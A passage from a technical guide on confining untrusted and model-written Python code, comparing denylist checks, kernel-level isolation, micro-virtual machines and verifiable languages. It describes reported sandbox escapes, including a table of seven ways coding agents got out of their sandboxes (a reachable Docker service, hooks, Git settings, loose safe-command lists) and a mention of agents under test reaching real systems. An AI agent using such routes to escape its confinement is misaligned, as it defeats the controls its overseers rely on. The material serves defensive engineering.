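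Patching does stop some attacks. An attacker who has only copied a published exploit will fail against a patched host, and so will a model that happens to find a known gap. A fix can also remove a whole class of holes. For instance, comparing exact types blocks every string subclass, whichever method it overrides.

But these projects show little sign that holes became harder to find. The first hole in pysandbox took three months to find, and after three years of repairs a contest turned up two in less than a day. vm2 had more reported escapes in May 2026 than in any round of patching before Simek resigned. A motivated group could still find holes quickly after years of patching, though these figures don't show that the software was getting worse, because they partly reflect how many people were looking and how hard they tried.

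The number of holes that remain matters more than the number already fixed. Suppose there are 100 ways around a denylist, all equally easy to find, and the developer has closed 30. An attacker who independently discovers one of the 100 has a 70% chance that it still works. If the next patch blocks a single name, the chance falls to 69%. Blocking `__self__` leaves most of the other holes open but does not create a new one, so OSV's advisory on the fourth PraisonAI escape exaggerates when it claims that each patch to a denylist introduces a new opportunity for a bypass.

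Patches also have to reach the hosts in time. In May 2026, PraisonAI's maintainers disclosed a flaw, unrelated to `execute_code`, that let anybody use one of its servers without logging in. The Hacker News' *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Auth Bypass Targeted Within Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first targeted probe 3 hours and 44 minutes later. The probe only tested whether a server was vulnerable, but few companies could have installed the patch by then.

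To patch pysandbox, Stinner had to remove parts of the language, because attackers used the same features as honest code, and by the end hardly any of it was left to protect. This weakens the comparison with Linux, whose developers can usually fix a bug without taking anything away from ordinary programs.

A developer can decide in advance when to stop patching. Adding another rule is probably a waste of effort if a new bypass belongs to a class that an earlier patch was supposed to close, or if the fix would break programs that users need. The developer should then treat the check as a way to catch mistakes, and move the code to a process where an attacker would gain very little by escaping.

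## Enforcing the limits in the operating system

A static check needs a rule for each way of opening a file in Python, and its author may not know them all. One rule in the kernel covers them all, because they all use the same few system calls.

Linux has only a few hundred system calls, and an ordinary process cannot open a file, contact the network or start a program without them. Code that has recovered every builtin and module in its process is still subject to the operating system's limits on that process. It can get past them only by exploiting a mistake in the kernel, in the settings, or in an outside program that trusts the process.

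Python's developers recommend this boundary. In *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, a discussion on Python's forum, a developer asked whether *subinterpreters* (separate interpreters inside one process) could confine untrusted code. Several contributors who had tried to restrict Python from inside warned against it, and one noted that each subinterpreter still has the full power of the Python runtime. Another wrote, "Run the Python process in a sandbox, don't run a sandbox in Python". Nick Coghlan had given Stinner much the same answer in 2013, saying he trusted only platform mechanisms, such as Linux containers, and those only "remotely".

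### Limits on a single process

Every process runs under a user account, and the kernel checks a file's permissions against that account before opening the file. If only the host's account may read the password file, code running under a separate account cannot open it. But a separate account does not block the network or stop an endless loop, and the code can still read any file that every account may read.

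*Resource limits* cap what a process can use up. The host can start this script as a new process, with no environment variables, and send it the code to run:

```python
import resource, sys

resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (5, 5))             # seconds of processor time
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (10**9, 10**9))      # bytes of address space
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_FSIZE, (10**6, 10**6))   # bytes in any one file
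exec(sys.stdin.read(), {})
```

The second number in each pair is a ceiling that an ordinary process cannot raise once it is set. These limits stop both `while True: pass` and `9**9**9**9`. The host also needs its own timer, because a program uses no processor time while it sleeps.

*Running Untrusted Python Code*, a programmer's account of building such a sandbox, uses the same three limits, with the last also meant to stop endless printing. But that limit applies only to files, and a host normally collects output through a pipe, so the host must stop reading after a set amount. The limits also apply to each process separately, so code that starts a hundred processes gets a hundred allowances. *Control groups*, or cgroups, cap the total memory, processor time and number of processes for a whole group of processes.

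A *namespace* gives a process its own view of part of the system, which can leave out resources the code shouldn't use, much as an installation can leave out a module. In a network namespace without an outside connection, code can create a socket but can't reach other machines. A mount namespace can contain only the files the task needs, and a process namespace hides the other programs running on the machine.

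*seccomp* ("secure computing mode") is a Linux feature that filters a process's system calls. The sandbox in *Running Untrusted Python Code* lets the process write to its two output streams, and forbidden system calls fail with the error "operation not permitted". The process can't remove the filter once it is in place. Python opens files to import most modules, so the script should import the modules the code needs before installing a filter this strict.

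A seccomp filter can compare numbers but cannot check a file name, because the system call passes only the name's memory address. If another program reads the name and approves it, a second thread in the untrusted process can change the name before the kernel reads it. Linux's io_uring interface also lets a process queue file and network operations without a separate system call for each. The filter does not check those operations, so it should block io_uring altogether.

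Landlock, a newer Linux feature, fills part of this gap. It lets an ordinary process give up access to folders and to TCP ports (the numbered endpoints of most network connections), and the kernel checks the actual file being opened. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a tool for AI agents on developers' own computers. The kernel enforces the rules that never change. When a decision depends on a value such as a connection's address, a supervisor process copies the address, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. This is the same precaution as compiling the syntax tree that the checker examined.

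Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten of Wang and Zheng's tests, which covered reading, writing, connecting and exceeding the limits. The tests used ordinary operations and included no attempts to break out. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend a micro-virtual machine for a service that runs code from hostile customers.

### Containers, gVisor and micro-virtual machines

A *container* combines most of these features. Docker and similar tools set it up with its own files, namespaces and cgroup, and usually a seccomp filter. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out.

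gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts. The Sentry, an ordinary program written mostly in the memory-safe language Go, receives the container's system calls and carries out much of a Linux kernel's work itself. The Gofer handles files for it. An attacker who finds a bug in Linux's code for some rare system call will probably not reach that code through gVisor. The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some operations, though, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor lacks some system calls and so runs fewer programs than Docker.

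A *micro-virtual machine* runs its own complete kernel, and a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate it from the host. Code that takes over the guest kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. Each emulated device may contain bugs, so Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud functions, emulates only a few devices. According to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), it has network and storage devices but doesn't support USB or graphics processors. The host can also leave out the network device and give the guest only a private channel to one program, as Tracekit Box does.

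### What isolation costs

*Nanvix* (2026), a paper on an operating system for short cloud functions, compares several kinds of isolation on one machine, using a tiny web server as the test program. The table gives median times. The time to first reply includes starting everything from nothing and setting up the network.

| Isolation | First reply | Later replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3.3 ms | 0.12 ms |
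| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | Not reported |
| Firecracker, booted from scratch | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms |

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a running system's memory, and restoring one skips the boot.

Startup times depend heavily on which steps are timed. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) reports only 94 ms for a Firecracker start from scratch, and 30 ms if the network adapter already exists, because its timing ends when the software inside is ready. For containers, *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports 44 ms for runc, the low-level program that creates them, and 61 ms on a busy processor. Wang and Zheng ran a trivial command under Sandlock in about 6 ms and found that full Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second.

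For Python, loading the libraries can take longer than setting up the isolation. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container with pandas and two machine-learning libraries took 17.4 seconds to start when the machine did not yet have the files. Downloading and unpacking the libraries took 15 of those seconds. Even with the files in place and already compiled, importing a single library took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot that already contained the library took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

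Restoring a snapshot also takes about 0.003 seconds longer for each additional megabyte, so a single snapshot with every popular library would be slow to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore keep several small snapshots. For each script, their system clones a new container from the most suitable snapshot and destroys the container afterwards, so no script runs in a container that another has used.

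Once the code is running, the slowdown depends on what it does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and slows file reads by 20 to 40%. This has little effect on the agents' overall speed, since each call to their language model takes 0.5 to 3 seconds. *ParaCell* (2026) reports slowdowns of up to 50% in containers based on virtual machines for programs that access scattered addresses in a large memory, because the processor has to translate every address twice.

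Start-up time matters much more for very small jobs. When every request in the *Nanvix* tests needed a new environment, the server handled 4,310 requests a second with ordinary processes, 43 with Firecracker and fewer than 9 with gVisor. If a spreadsheet spent a quarter of a second on a container for each of 10,000 formulas, running them one after another would take more than 40 minutes, so it needs one container for the whole document.

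Isolation also breaks some programs. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a micro-virtual machine for coding agents on Apple computers, tests five such sandboxes on 23 everyday capabilities. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each pass 19 tests, and the other three each pass 12. The tests come from SideKernel's own developers and reflect what they wanted it to do, but it still fails four of them.

### PyPy's controller process

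PyPy, an alternative to the standard Python interpreter, has a sandboxed version that creates a narrow interface without the operating system's help. If the code calls `open("prices.csv")`, the interpreter sends the request through a pipe to a separate controller process and waits for the answer, instead of opening the file itself. Depending on the host's policy, the controller may return the file's real contents, return different contents or report an error.

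In *A second life for the Sandbox*, Rigo explains that untrusted code can use the whole language, with no restrictions on its syntax. The method suits complete programs, but not snippets that have to share objects with a larger program. Rigo considers it much more flexible than seccomp. The controller receives a file's name as plain data that the untrusted process can't change afterwards.

The protection still depends on PyPy's compiled code, where a memory error could let an attacker make system calls without going through the controller. Running the interpreter under a seccomp filter that permits little more than reading from and writing to the pipe would guard against this.

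Few people used the sandbox, and PyPy's core developers largely stopped maintaining it. In 2019, the British company Anvil, which was still using a very old version, paid for a month of work to port it to Python 3. A developer who wants to use it should first find out who maintains it now.

### The same code in four places

Suppose that a host keeps its database password in a file that only its own account can read. A piece of code has got past the static check and the runtime guards, and now tries three things:

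```python
open("/srv/assistant/password").read()
socket.create_connection(("198.51.100.7", 443))
subprocess.run(["ls"])
```

The kernel receives requests to open a file, to connect to an address, and to create a process and load the program `ls` into it.

| Where the code runs | Reads the password | Opens the connection | Starts the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the host's own process | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the host's permissions |
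| In a plain child process under the same account | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the host's permissions |
| In a container without network or secrets | No: the file is not there | No: there is no route out | Yes, if the image contains it, but inside the same limits |
| In a micro-virtual machine without network or secrets | No: the file is not on its disk | No: it has no network device | Yes, but only inside the virtual machine |

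The plain child process adds almost no security here, because it runs under the same account as the host and the kernel grants permissions by account. It does protect the host from a crash, and it has its own memory, so a password that exists only in the host's memory is harder to get.

The container and the virtual machine give the same results because the developer left the network and the password out of both. If the developer copied the password into the virtual machine and gave it a network connection, the code could read the password and use the connection, no matter how good the hypervisor was. The virtual machine is worth its extra overhead only when an attacker has a working exploit for the kernel, because the exploit then reaches a guest kernel that the host was going to discard, instead of reaching the host as it would from a container.

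Neither stops the code from starting `ls`. A seccomp filter could, but `ls` would run under the same limits as the code that started it, so there is little reason to worry.

### n8n's two modes

n8n's internal mode, in which the task runner shares n8n's account, corresponds to the second row of the table. In external mode, the runner has its own container, known as a *sidecar*. The runner receives its tasks from n8n over a network connection and identifies itself with a shared secret, so this container is close to the third row but has a connection and one secret. The same syntax-tree check examines the code in both modes, according to Nehorai.

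In June 2026, that check failed again. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) says that a user with permission to edit workflows could escape and run any code "on the task runner container". The flaw scores 8.5 for severity, or 7.1 on the newer version of the scale, and is fixed in versions 1.123.48, 2.21.8 and 2.22.4. MITRE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) lists no known exploitation and rates the technical impact as partial. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50150 · Npm · N8N* (2026) repeats the advice for operators who could not upgrade at once, which is to disable Python steps or let only fully trusted people edit workflows, and warns that neither removes the risk entirely.

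OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) describes an escape in May with the same result, and there were others in January (CVE-2026-0863) and February. In external mode, an attacker using any of these four would have needed another exploit to get from the container to n8n's database and stored credentials. The container would have limited the damage even though nobody knew in advance what the check would miss.

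The May and June advisories mention only the container. Internal mode has no such container, so operators who use it should not take reassurance from them. n8n has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0 and plans to remove it.

In external mode, tasks on the same runner may still be exposed to each other, as NVD warned of the February escape, although n8n's *Harden task runners* calls the sidecar "a fully isolated environment". The guide recommends an account without privileges, a read-only file system with a small temporary folder, and an image without a shell or package manager. It also gives a rule for AppArmor, a Linux system of per-program restrictions, that stops code from reading the environment variables of processes in the container, which include the shared secret. None of these measures separates customers whose tasks share a runner, so each customer needs a separate container.

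### What the kernel cannot protect

The kernel controls what enters and leaves a process, but not what happens to the objects inside it. If a host passes a live `order` object to `exec()`, the code can change the price without making a system call. Snippets from two customers in one interpreter can also read each other's variables. To separate them, the host has to run each snippet in its own process and send it a copy of the data as text, such as JSON. The host should not accept results in Python's pickle format, because loading a pickled object can run code in the host.

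A permitted action can still be harmful, as when an assistant sends a report to an outsider. Wang and Zheng explain that limiting the network to a list of addresses protects less than it seems to, because code that is allowed to contact a service can also use it to pass data to an attacker. Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method and path, but for encrypted connections this works only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read its traffic.

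Processes on one machine can also affect each other through the resources they share. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), programs in ordinary containers and in gVisor slowed down as neighbouring programs used more memory, because they were all waiting for the same locks in the host's kernel. Programs in Firecracker started more slowly but then ran at a steady speed. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* describes information leaking between containers, and between virtual machines, through the kernel's in-memory copies of files they share. gVisor may not prevent this, since it may give containers the same underlying copy. A service that runs code for competing customers should avoid sharing files between them and use separate machines for the most sensitive data.

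### How the isolation fails

The kernel has bugs. Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that became public in 2016, let ordinary processes write to files they had permission only to read. A container does not protect against such a flaw if the code inside it can make the system calls involved. The host has to install kernel and hypervisor updates as promptly as fixes for its checker.

Wrong settings and programs outside the sandbox that trust the code inside it probably cause more trouble than kernel bugs. During 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven problems in four coding agents that run on developers' own computers. They work for Pillar, a security company that sells a product to monitor such agents, but the agents' makers fixed five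 of the problems and accepted the other two as valid.

| What let the agent out | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A macOS sandbox profile that allowed everything it did not forbid | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but considered the flaw difficult to exploit |
| A Docker service on the same computer that took orders from the agent | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| A Python interpreter in the project folder, which the agent altered and an editor extension ran | Cursor | Fixed |
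| Git settings in a folder that was not called `.git` | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Hooks, commands that a settings file tells the program to run at certain moments | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 as CVE-2026-48124 |
| A list of safe commands that ignored their arguments | Codex | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| A task file that the editor later ran | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but considered the flaw difficult to exploit |

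Two of these involve mistakes also found in static checks. The macOS profile was a denylist, and the list of safe commands allowed `git show` by name, although some arguments change what the command does.

Access to the Docker service causes a different kind of failure. The service runs outside the sandbox with wide powers over the computer, and it carries out the requests it receives. An agent that could not start a program on the host directly could therefore do so through Docker. The sandbox worked as designed, but the developer had left the service reachable from inside it. Databases, build servers and cloud tools that accept any request from the same machine create the same problem.

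In four of the seven cases, the agent only wrote files that it had permission to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox then executed them, or followed settings in them that named a command to execute. A coding agent must be able to change the project, and a modern project folder contains many files that make an editor or Git run code. Blocking those files by name is unreliable because Git can use a folder not called `.git`. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval when an agent changes such files and running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent.

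Most hosts that only need an answer can avoid the problem. For example, after the code analyses a sales table, the host can delete the container's files and keep only a size-limited result, which it treats as data.

### Combining both kinds of limit

Wang and Zheng's rule for Sandlock is to enforce each policy at the earliest point that can decide it soundly. For the host that runs model-written code on a copy of a sales table, this gives each of its four promises to the operating system and leaves the static check a supporting job:

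| Promise | What enforces it | What the static check adds |
|---|---|---|
| The code cannot read any file other than the table | A container that holds only Python, its libraries and the table | An error that names the line |
| The code cannot obtain the database password | The password is not in the container | Nothing |
| The code cannot open a network connection | A network namespace without a connection | An early refusal of `import socket`, so that the model can rewrite the code |
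| The code stops within 60 seconds | A timer in the host that ends the whole container | A refusal of obvious endless loops |

The first promise now covers files of any value, since Python's own library files contain no secrets.

The developer should set up the container first and test it with the static check switched off. Every test program should then run, but none should return the random words that stand in for a secret file and the password, or connect to the developer's test server. If any of these protections holds only with the check switched on, the container's settings need work. Once the container passes, the developer can switch the check back on and make it as strict as users will tolerate. Fixing a wrong refusal is now safer, because removing a rule no longer exposes the password.

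Some tasks need private data, outside text and a network connection, so a single container running the whole task has to allow all three. The developer can instead split the task into stages that run in separate processes. For example, one stage can read customer records without network access, while another contacts the web and receives only what the first stage passes to it. Sandlock connects the stages with pipes and gives each its own permissions. A compromised stage can still pass false or harmful text to the next, so the receiving stage has to validate it.

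When the code has to work on live objects in the host's process, as scripts in a content management system do, runtime guards are the only barrier between the code and those objects. The developer can still put the whole host process in a container and keep the credentials in another process, which carries out a few specific requests and checks each one.

Operations that the kernel blocks are worth logging. If code that passed the static check tries to connect to the network, either the check has a gap or somebody is looking for one. The developer can add a rule to close a gap, but should stop the job and examine where its input came from before assuming that the attempt was a mistake.

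## Languages designed so that a check can be trusted

Every major web browser runs WebAssembly from websites its user knows nothing about, and Linux runs small programs inside its own kernel. Both check each program without running it and rely on the result. A static check can therefore protect something valuable, if the language makes such a check possible. The designers of these two languages decided what a check had to prove, then left out the features that would have prevented the proof.

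### WebAssembly validation

WebAssembly, the instruction format that Pyodide uses, works on a stack of values with a few fixed types, such as `i32` for 32-bit integers. This function doubles a number:

```
(func (param i32) (result i32)
  local.get 0     ;; stack: i32
  i32.const 2     ;; stack: i32 i32
  i32.mul)        ;; stack: i32
```

Each instruction has a declared effect on the stack. For example, `i32.mul` takes two 32-bit integers off it and puts one back. The validator goes through the function once, without calculating any values, and keeps a list of the types on the stack, shown here in the comments. At the end, the list matches the declared result, so the function is valid. If the second instruction were `f64.const 2`, which pushes a floating-point number, the validator would reject the module at `i32.mul`.

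The check needs only one pass because jumps are structured. A jump can only go to the end of a surrounding block or back to the start of a surrounding loop, and the types at those points are known in advance. The program can't jump into the middle of an instruction or into its data. Its instructions are also outside the memory it can write to, so it can't change them after the check.

The engine ensures that every read and write falls inside the program's own block of memory, and stops the program if one does not, so the validator does not try to predict which addresses the program will use. No instruction opens a file or a network connection, so a module that imports nothing can only calculate. To do anything else, a module must list the functions it imports, with their types, and the host controls what it supplies.

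Validation and the memory checks together guarantee that a program never applies an instruction to values of the wrong type, jumps outside its own code or accesses the host's memory. In 2018, Conrad Watt, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a proof that the type rules provide their share of this guarantee, and found several errors in the official specification in the process. The proof does not show that a program will finish or give the right answer, and a C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overwrite its own data by mistake.

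The proof also covers only the specification, not the engines that implement it. Attackers study these engines closely because browsers depend on them. In March 2023, the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used engine, fixed a compiler bug that miscalculated some addresses on common processors (CVE-2023-26489). A valid module could use the bug to read and write far outside its own memory. Because of such bugs, browsers also run web code in a process with few permissions. Pyodide's failures came instead from functions supplied by the host that could run text as JavaScript.

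### The eBPF verifier

eBPF is a small instruction set for programs that run inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network packets or record which files a process opens. A mistake there could crash the whole machine, so the kernel verifies each program when somebody loads it.

The verifier simulates the program along its possible paths. For each of the 11 registers, it records whether the register holds a number or a pointer and, for a number, the smallest and largest values it could have. Developers often write eBPF programs in C:

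```c
if (i < 16)
    total += table[i];
```

Suppose `table` has 16 entries and `i` is an unsigned number from a network packet. Before the test, `i` could have any value. The verifier follows both outcomes of the test. If the test succeeds, the verifier narrows the range of `i` to 0 to 15, so the read must fall inside the table, and if it fails, the program skips the read. Without the test, the verifier would reject the program, even if no packet ever contained a number above 15.

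Twenty such tests in a row can produce more than a million paths. To save work, the verifier stops checking a path when it reaches a point in a state that an earlier, successful path already covered. It rejects any program that would require examining more than a million instructions in total, including some long but harmless programs.

A program that passes the verifier will finish and will access only memory it is allowed to use. It can call only certain kernel functions, with arguments of the right kind. But those functions are ordinary kernel code, which the verifier doesn't examine. One of them, `bpf_loop`, repeats a piece of the program up to about eight million times. Calls to it can be nested, so a program that is certain to finish can still take thousands of years.

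Researchers have broken the verifier several times. At the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking contest, Manfred Paul took control of a Linux machine through an error in how the verifier calculated ranges for 32-bit operations (CVE-2020-8835). The calculated range did not include the register's real value, so a program passed the check and then wrote to kernel memory it should not have reached. A similar error with other 32-bit operations followed in 2021 (CVE-2021-3490).

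Since version 5.16, Linux by default lets only privileged users load eBPF programs, partly because of these errors and partly because of attacks that exploit the processor itself. These programs now come mostly from administrators and the tools they install. The verifier therefore mainly protects the kernel from mistakes by users who are already trusted, so it is much weaker evidence than WebAssembly that a host can safely run a stranger's code.

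### Object capabilities

An *object capability* is a reference to an object that also serves as the permission to use it. In an object-capability language, code can obtain a reference only by creating the object, by being given it at the start, or by receiving it from code that already has it. A developer can therefore work out what the code can do by looking at the objects it receives. Python allows many other ways to obtain a reference. For example, a program that receives `print` can reach every other builtin through `print.__self__`.

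JavaScript is a better starting point because nothing outside a function can read its private variables. However, all the code in a JavaScript program normally shares the same built-in objects and can alter them. Hardened JavaScript, which the software company Agoric and others developed, removes this and several other ways for code to affect or reach what it was not given:

```javascript
import 'ses';
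lockdown();

const order = { total: 120, customer: "Ada" };
const readTotal = harden(() => order.total);

const visitor = new Compartment({ readTotal });
visitor.evaluate('readTotal() * 2');   // 240
```

`lockdown()` freezes the shared built-in objects, and `harden()` freezes `readTotal`, the function that the host passes to the visiting code. The `Compartment` runs that code with its own set of global names, to which the host has added only `readTotal`. The code can read the total, but it can't change it or access the customer's identity. This protection depends on `readTotal` returning only the total, since the code would have access to the whole order if the function returned it.

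Nehorai's escape from n8n's expressions would fail in Hardened JavaScript for two reasons. Hardened JavaScript runs all code in strict mode, where `with` is a syntax error. The `Function` constructor, which was the attack's target, can also run a string only with the names that the compartment already has.

MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, relies on Hardened JavaScript to run extensions by outside developers. Hardened JavaScript has had at least one serious hole, CVE-2023-39532, in a check that still depended on matching text. JavaScript's `import()` expression loads a module from the host, and `lockdown()` cannot replace it as it would a function because it is part of the syntax. Hardened JavaScript therefore searched the source text for it. The search ignored `import` after a dot, because `parts.import()` is an ordinary method call, but it also ignored `import` after the three dots that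 copy one object's contents into another.

A compartment does not limit time or memory. An endless loop inside it stops everything else on the same thread, so the host must run code that might contain one in a separate process.

### CaMeL and the origin of a value

In the earlier example, `send(report, to=address)`, the syntax tree doesn't show whether the address belongs to the user's manager or an outsider. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, deals with this case. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model processes untrusted text, such as emails, and has no tools. CaMeL's interpreter then runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may see it.

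If `address` came from notes that an outsider could have edited, the interpreter still has a record of that when the plan reaches `send`. It applies the host's policy before making the call and, depending on the policy, may refuse the call or ask the user.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python, even in a restricted form, is a poor choice for these plans because dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection (introspection) make it hard to guarantee where information goes. For example, a plan might divide by one digit of a private number and then fetch a web page. If the digit is zero, the division raises an exception and the fetch never happens. Whoever runs the website therefore learns something about the number, even though the request does not contain it. The paper proposes replacing Python with a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditions.

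CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether malicious instructions hidden in the data an assistant reads can redirect its tool calls. It does not test how well CaMeL's interpreter would withstand a program written to escape from it, and the published code carries a warning that it may contain bugs. The design reduces the risk of an escape, though, because the model that writes the plan never reads text from outsiders.

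### Monty and its bounty

Pydantic, which makes a popular Python library for checking data, wrote Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python 3.14. Monty is written in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most memory errors. The central claim of Pydantic's *Security Model* is that code running in Monty cannot open a file because the interpreter contains no operation that does so. When the code requests a file or calls a host function, Monty pauses it and sends the host a description of the request. By default, the only things the code can access outside the interpreter are the clock and a source of random numbers.

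A host can expose an object, such as an order, to the code by listing the attributes the code may read and the methods it may call. Both lists start empty. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has also set rules for that object. Functions have no attributes, according to Pydantic's *Limitations*, so code cannot get from `print` to the builtins.

Monty permits `eval` and `exec`, which almost every filter for ordinary Python bans. Code run from a string this way has the same limits and access as the code that called it, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding an operation in the string.

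Unlike the developers of most such systems, Pydantic has paid people to attack it. In a contest called Hack Monty, anybody could send code to a server and try to read a secret from its environment. The first round drew almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses, Pydantic reports, and somebody obtained the secret within 48 hours. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs won $5,000 for the first report.

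The flaw was in Monty's garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects a program no longer uses. The collector did not track lists that Monty was sorting, so it could free such a list and let an object of the attacker's choice take its place. Rust would normally have turned this into a crash, but Monty's developers had used `unsafe` code, for which the compiler cannot guarantee memory safety, in the part that manages references between objects. The attack used only permitted Python, including an ordinary call to `sort`, so no list of forbidden names would have stopped it. Pydantic fixed the collector in version 0.0.16 and audited the rest of the `unsafe` code.

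Nobody escaped in the second round, which began at the end of May 2026, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. A third round in August offered up to $20,000, but no result seems to have been published. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had a coding agent examine Monty's limits on time, memory and recursion, which appeared to work.

Pydantic sees it as a sign of good design that more than a million requests exposed only one hole, but many of those requests may have been variations on one idea. The second round is better evidence because it lasted about two months and entrants could study how the first was won.

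Since the first round, Pydantic has moved Monty into a worker process with no environment variables. A crash now ends only the worker, and the host's secrets are not in the worker's memory. But Monty adds no container or system-call filter, so code that took over a local worker could still read any file that the host's account can read. Prefect, whose software runs Monty by default, helped fund the second round because, in words quoted by Pydantic, "a sandbox escape is a host compromise" when Monty runs inside an application. A worker serves up to 1,000 sessions by default, and Pydantic advises replacing it after every session if the users don't trust each other.

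Pydantic's *Monty* reports that getting a new sandbox and running `1 + 1` takes 0.8 milliseconds, against 195 for Docker. The comparison favours Monty because it takes a worker from a pool that is already running, while Docker starts a container from scratch. Even so, Monty would suit a spreadsheet with 10,000 formulas from different users much better than a separate container for each formula.

### STELP's evaluation

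*STELP*, from researchers at the bank Capital One, first checks that every node in the syntax tree is on a configurable allowlist. It then translates the program into calls to its own functions, one for each type of node, which carry out the original operations and apply the host's limits. To run `x = 1 + 3`, for example, it evaluates the two constants, adds them and records the new value of `x`. Calls to outside tools go through a separate proxy service with time limits and automatic retries.

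The researchers ran 361 programs from a public dataset in STELP, and all of them gave the same output as in ordinary Python. They had chosen programs that fitted STELP's configuration, so the result shows that STELP runs its subset of Python correctly, but not how many ordinary programs fall inside it.

STELP's safety test started with 164 harmless programs from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Llama 3.3 70B inserted 12 kinds of unsafe code, and people removed the faulty results, which left 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, the comparison tool, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

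| What stopped the unsafe program | Programs |
|---|---|
| A call to a function that was not on the list | 311 |
| `while True` | 70 |
| A key, type, overflow or division error | 30 |
| An import that was not on the list | 22 |
| The time limit | 19 |
| A limit on stack depth or nested loops | 13 |
| A node type that was not on the list | 5 |

Two-thirds of the programs failed because they called a function that the harmless programs never needed. This was an easy test, because the researchers had written the list of allowed functions to permit little more than the harmless programs required. Most of the 30 programs that stopped with key, type, overflow or division errors would probably have stopped in ordinary Python too. One of the 12 kinds of "unsafe" code writes past the end of a list, which is dangerous in C but only raises an error in Python.

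The paper describes no attempt to get past STELP. The model that wrote the unsafe code was told to insert a particular fault, not to hide it from a checker. The configuration also permits attribute access and the modules `random` and `string`. `random` keeps a reference to `os`, and `string`'s `Formatter` class has helped code get past the guards in RestrictedPython and django-moo. STELP may well block these routes, but the paper reports no test of them. Like smolagents' evaluator, STELP runs inside ordinary Python and has to apply every rule in every function that needs it.

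The added time was small for most programs. On 262 programs, each run 30 times, the median increase over `exec()` was 0.19 milliseconds. A few slow programs raised the mean to 4.93 milliseconds. The slowest took an extra 520 milliseconds and would have exceeded the safety test's limit of 200 milliseconds.

The paper also reports that when STELP explained each refusal to Llama 3.3 70B, the model repaired 90.2% of the samples in fewer than two retries, while 8% needed more than ten.

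### What these designs have that Python lacks

| Language | Operations | Ways to reach the host | What defines correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | A few hundred simple instructions | Imported functions | A formal specification |
| eBPF | A small set of simple instructions | Certain kernel functions | A published standard for the instructions; mostly the verifier's own code for its rules |
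| Hardened JavaScript | Most of JavaScript | Objects that the host supplies | The JavaScript standard and Hardened JavaScript's rules |
| CaMeL | A subset of Python | Tools, if the policy allows the call | The host's policies |
| Monty | A subset of Python | Host functions, objects and folders | CPython 3.14, apart from listed differences, and a written security model |
| STELP | A configurable subset of Python | Listed tools and modules | CPython's output and the host's configuration |
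| Ordinary Python | The whole language | Any object, module or frame in the process | A reference manual without security rules |

The checker for invoice formulas has the same advantages on a tiny scale.

A specification determines whether an unexpected result is a bug. If a WebAssembly program reads the host's memory, the engine is wrong, and its developers can fix it without breaking legitimate programs. When `print.__self__` returns the `builtins` module, Python is working correctly, so a Python sandbox has to forbid behavior that the language guarantees.

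Hardened JavaScript keeps most of JavaScript, which shows that a language doesn't have to be tiny to be safe. Its safety depends more on giving code no access by default than on a short list of operations. But a language with fewer operations leaves its developers less code to get right. The eBPF verifier has grown to more than 20,000 lines of C, and an error in any of its range calculations can expose the kernel.

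### Powerful host functions and missing libraries

None of these designs protects a host that hands over too much. A developer might give code in Monty this function for reading reports:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("/srv/reports/" + name).read()
```

The function runs on the host with all the host's permissions. A `name` that begins with `../` leads out of the reports folder, so the code can request any file the host can read. Monty would pass on the request, as designed. A safer function would accept a report number and look up the file name in a fixed dictionary. The host can also give Monty access to the folder itself. Monty then opens the folder once and resolves every path relative to it, so `..` and links to other folders can't lead outside.

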